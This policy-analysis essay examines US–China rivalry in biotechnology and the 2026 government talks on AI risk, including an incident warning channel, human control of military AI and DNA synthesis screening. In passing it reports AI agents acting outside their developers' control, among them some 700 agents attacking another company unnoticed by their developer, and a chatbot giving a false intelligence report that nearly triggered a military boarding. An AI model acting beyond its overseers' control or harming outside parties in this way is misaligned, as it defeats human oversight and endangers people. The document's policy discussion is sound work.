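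Biodefence and other military uses of biotechnology come closer to an arms race. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) wants the American armed forces to use biotechnology "at scale", and says China intends to build a world-class military partly with biotechnology-powered troops. Much of what armies want from biology is lawful, including vaccines, better wound care, and fuel or materials made near the front. The commission's warning about genetically enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers" is a forecast, and its summary offers little evidence that such a programme is near success. Still, each military can cite the other's plans when it asks for money, and arms races often start this way.

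The evidence is weakest for weapons. The State Department has expressed concern about Chinese research with possible military uses and about an old programme that Beijing denies, but its public reports do not show that China is building biological weapons now or that it is responding to an American programme. The Treasury lists the proliferation of biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces (devices that link a brain to a computer) and harm to supply chains among its reasons for restricting investment, but does not show how much each contributed.

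Calling the whole contest an arms race could help turn it into one by spreading the kind of suspicion that Paxton fears. But a government that treated the contest as purely commercial could miss a weapons programme hidden in a busy industry, as the Soviet programme was for years.

### Whether the leader sets the safety rules

NSCEB argues that leadership serves safety as well as wealth. It wants the norms and standards of innovation to "align with American values and interests", and believes the leading country is best placed to set them. This is plausible, because a country with the biggest market and the tools that others want can make safety a condition of access, as the new American policy on DNA screening does for suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories. Companies might ignore the same rule if it came from a country far behind in the field.

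The history of genetic engineering gives the argument some support. American scientists led the field, and the safety rules they agreed at Asilomar influenced the practice of scientists elsewhere who already wanted to be careful. But the American lead also frightened Soviet leaders, who had no way of checking what the United States was doing, and it helped Yuri Ovchinnikov to persuade them that they needed a military programme.

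A country that leads in biotechnology will set strict rules only if it wants them. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry in 2001, when it rejected the protocol to the BWC, partly to protect that industry's secrets. Its current screening policy does not cover privately funded American laboratories. Fear of falling behind may weaken safety rules further. However, NSCEB's call for simpler regulation concerns familiar products, not dangerous pathogens, and the commission also wants Congress to promote "safe, secure, and responsible" research.

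The two parts of the American plan may work against each other. Standards spread through trade, shared projects and investment, and slowing China down would reduce all three. China could also make the leadership argument for itself, and if it took the lead in manufacturing, it could require foreign customers to follow its rules.

The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommends working with other countries on biosafety and biosecurity, "including China where prudent". Such cooperation would not require either country to lead in biotechnology. Chinese and American specialists wrote the Tianjin Guidelines together and also agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, while their governments were competing over almost everything else in the field.

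## The US–China talks on AI risk

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on the dangers of AI since 2024, while restricting each other's access to technology. An agreement between them on biological AI would not need the consent of the BWC's other members, and it would cover the two countries that make most of the models. So far, the published results of the talks concern nuclear weapons, military decisions and AI incidents in general.

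### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that the principle has remained untouched since.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details. Deccan Herald's *Trump China visit*, which summarizes the White House fact sheet on the trip, covers aircraft, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. Chow reports that concern had grown in both capitals since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an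 unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Progress was slow. Shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, an analyst quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article "AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington" thought a dialogue planned for before the summit was "entirely unlikely" to happen. The two sides did discuss AI in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for talks mainly about trade.

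Bessent wanted a channel through which each government could warn the other about serious AI incidents. The dangers under discussion included runaway agents, meaning AI systems that act outside their developers' control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). In a recent example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face raised the alarm.

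A military mistake may also have made the talks more urgent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary that first appeared on social media, cites a CNN report of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who had used a chatbot that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the report. The dates are consistent with a link, but neither government has connected the incident with the talks.

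Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and the warning channel at their Washington summit later that week. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies.

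### What each government published

No joint text is available for any of the 2026 meetings, so each government's version has to stand beside the other's.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Bessent described a planned emergency line and named runaway agents as a risk | One sentence on AI in a report about trade |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
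| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent said on television that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI | Both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The American and Chinese texts from September, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but Beijing kept writing "AI". The White House also wrote "by November", which is slightly looser than Beijing's "in November". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the November date to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

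The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. Bessent described a pledge that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. The pledge was in no written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so China has not publicly committed itself to Bessent's version. The American government has also not explained how much human involvement would be enough, which matters because an officer who approves a whole operation has much less control than one who approves each strike.

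Neither government's September statement on AI mentions biological risk. Both governments gave AI only a few sentences and named no particular danger. The published accounts of Shenzhen and press reports of Bessent's remarks do not mention biology either; his remarks concern runaway agents, cyberattacks and military decisions. The general phrase "risks and benefits" could cover biological risk, but neither government has said publicly that it does. The American omission is striking because a year earlier Trump had offered the United Nations an AI system to help enforce the BWC.

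The governments also disagree about where rules should come from. On 28 September China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but stressed the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). In Shenzhen Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own regulations.

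It is not clear whether the November dialogue took place. The governments had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still suggesting that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government is known to have announced that the meeting happened or what it produced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

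### What specialists could add

Unofficial talks can go further than official ones because their agreements do not bind governments. Such talks led the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association to declare jointly that nobody should create mirror organisms. Extending that agreement to AI would be harder because a model that could help design a mirror bacterium would also be useful for a great deal of ordinary biology, while the bacterium itself has few important uses.

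Outside experts advise on the official dialogue. In October 2026, experts met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to discuss practical ways to conduct it, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Bessent's list already includes two measures that might reduce biological risk: notice of incidents and shared testing methods. The governments could add common standards for DNA synthesis and joint action against terrorists or other non-state groups.

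Suppose a Chinese company notices a customer in a third country using its model to plan work on a dangerous virus. It closes the account, and the customer switches to an American model, much as some users Anthropic banned moved to more permissive products. A warning would help only if the Chinese company told its government, an official judged the case serious enough to pass on, and a US official quickly found the right American company, which could then search its accounts. If both countries required synthesis screening, DNA suppliers could also watch for related orders.

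Most of these steps do not exist yet. 李 and 赫德林 explain in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* that no federal law makes American AI companies report incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September does not require anyone to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system but has no power to enforce one. Washington may therefore have nothing to send through the channel, even if it is willing to use it.

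Yang describes the channel as an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November neither government had said what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu says Beijing does not want Washington alone to decide what counts as a serious threat to national security.

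### The case for starting with terrorists and accidents

The two governments could probably agree most easily on the biological dangers of terrorism and accidents. Neither would have to give up a weapon, admit to an old programme or let inspectors into a military laboratory, and an epidemic that began anywhere could reach both countries. Sharing warnings about terrorists also requires less trust than mutual restraint does, because a warning can be useful even from a government that cheats on something else.

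Former American officials make a broader argument for talking. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue lets Americans see where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. But she also mentioned learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, according to Chow. A Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to say as little as possible.

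Beijing may fear losing control more than it fears terrorists. China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and an American official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that such worries will lead to a deal. He considers it "a huge leap" to assume that Beijing wants to negotiate a solution, particularly while it believes it is behind.

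Beginning with terrorists fits poorly with the published evidence of misuse, because Anthropic's suspected cases all involved working scientists, most of them with some connection to a state. A government would readily report a lone extremist but would be much less willing to report its own institute. An agreement limited to non-state groups would be easier to reach partly because it would exclude state-linked cases.

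### Verification, leaks and chips

Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement with China, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A government that receives a warning can check much of it against its own companies' records. But if no warning comes, it cannot tell whether the other government had nothing to report, did not know about an incident, or hid one. The pledge on military AI is also hard to verify because neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

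Common synthesis standards would be the easiest measure to check, because each government could let the other send test orders to its suppliers. Agreeing on a list of dangerous sequences would be hard, because each government might suspect the other of using the list to burden its industry. The existing international standard for gene synthesis companies would be a more neutral starting point than either country's own rules.

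Joint testing of AI models poses a different problem because each side could learn too much from it. A realistic biology test may contain dangerous information, and a rival would also learn from the results where a model is strong and where its safeguards fail. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

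The governments could avoid much of this by sharing the design of tests without the dangerous content. American specialists could explain how many novices took part in a laboratory trial, what help the comparison group received and how the organisers scored the results. Chinese specialists could then repeat the trial in China with harmless tasks and their own models. Each side would learn whether the other's method was sound but would have to trust the reported results.

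On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent therefore leads both the AI dialogue with China and one of the departments behind the restrictions. The Treasury has also proposed the ban on American investment in Chinese biotechnology.

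These controls have not stopped the talks. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda in September, and that China attended even though three American agencies had just accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. Bessent maintains that competition does not affect the agreement on military AI. But the accusations make joint testing harder, because a Chinese team that tested an American model with thousands of questions would collect the kind of material that distillation requires. The restrictions may also add to the wider suspicion that Paxton describes.

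### A hotline or a disease report

Yang thinks the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis is the wrong model for the new channel, though commentators often compare the two. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, whereas AI models spread through markets. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models, Chinese models' share of traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. An incident could therefore begin with a private user in a country that is not part of the talks. Yang would treat AI risk more like a pathogen and build an early-warning system.

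Disease reporting already works roughly this way. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may become an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government about reports from other sources. Each country has an office that handles these messages around the clock, so the system does not depend on two senior politicians being available to talk.

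In an AI version, companies could report suspicious events to a technical office in their own country, and the two offices would exchange warnings before anyone knew the cause. The offices should also accept reports from victims, since Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. For biological misuse, they could receive reports of refused DNA orders and closed AI accounts, which may each look harmless alone. More countries could join later, which a private line between Washington and Beijing does not allow.

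COVID-19 showed the weakness of this model. The WHO cannot force a government to report an outbreak or admit investigators, and the country that reports first may suffer travel bans, lost trade and years of blame. The United States and China still disagree about how the pandemic began. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an AI incident would remember that dispute and could expect Washington to cite the report to argue for tighter chip controls. An American official might fear that Beijing would use a report to embarrass the company involved.

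Concealment would also be easier than with disease. An outbreak eventually fills hospitals, and travellers carry it abroad, so a government can delay the news but seldom suppress it for good. But if an AI company blocks a user seeking help with a pathogen, the only evidence may be on the company's servers.
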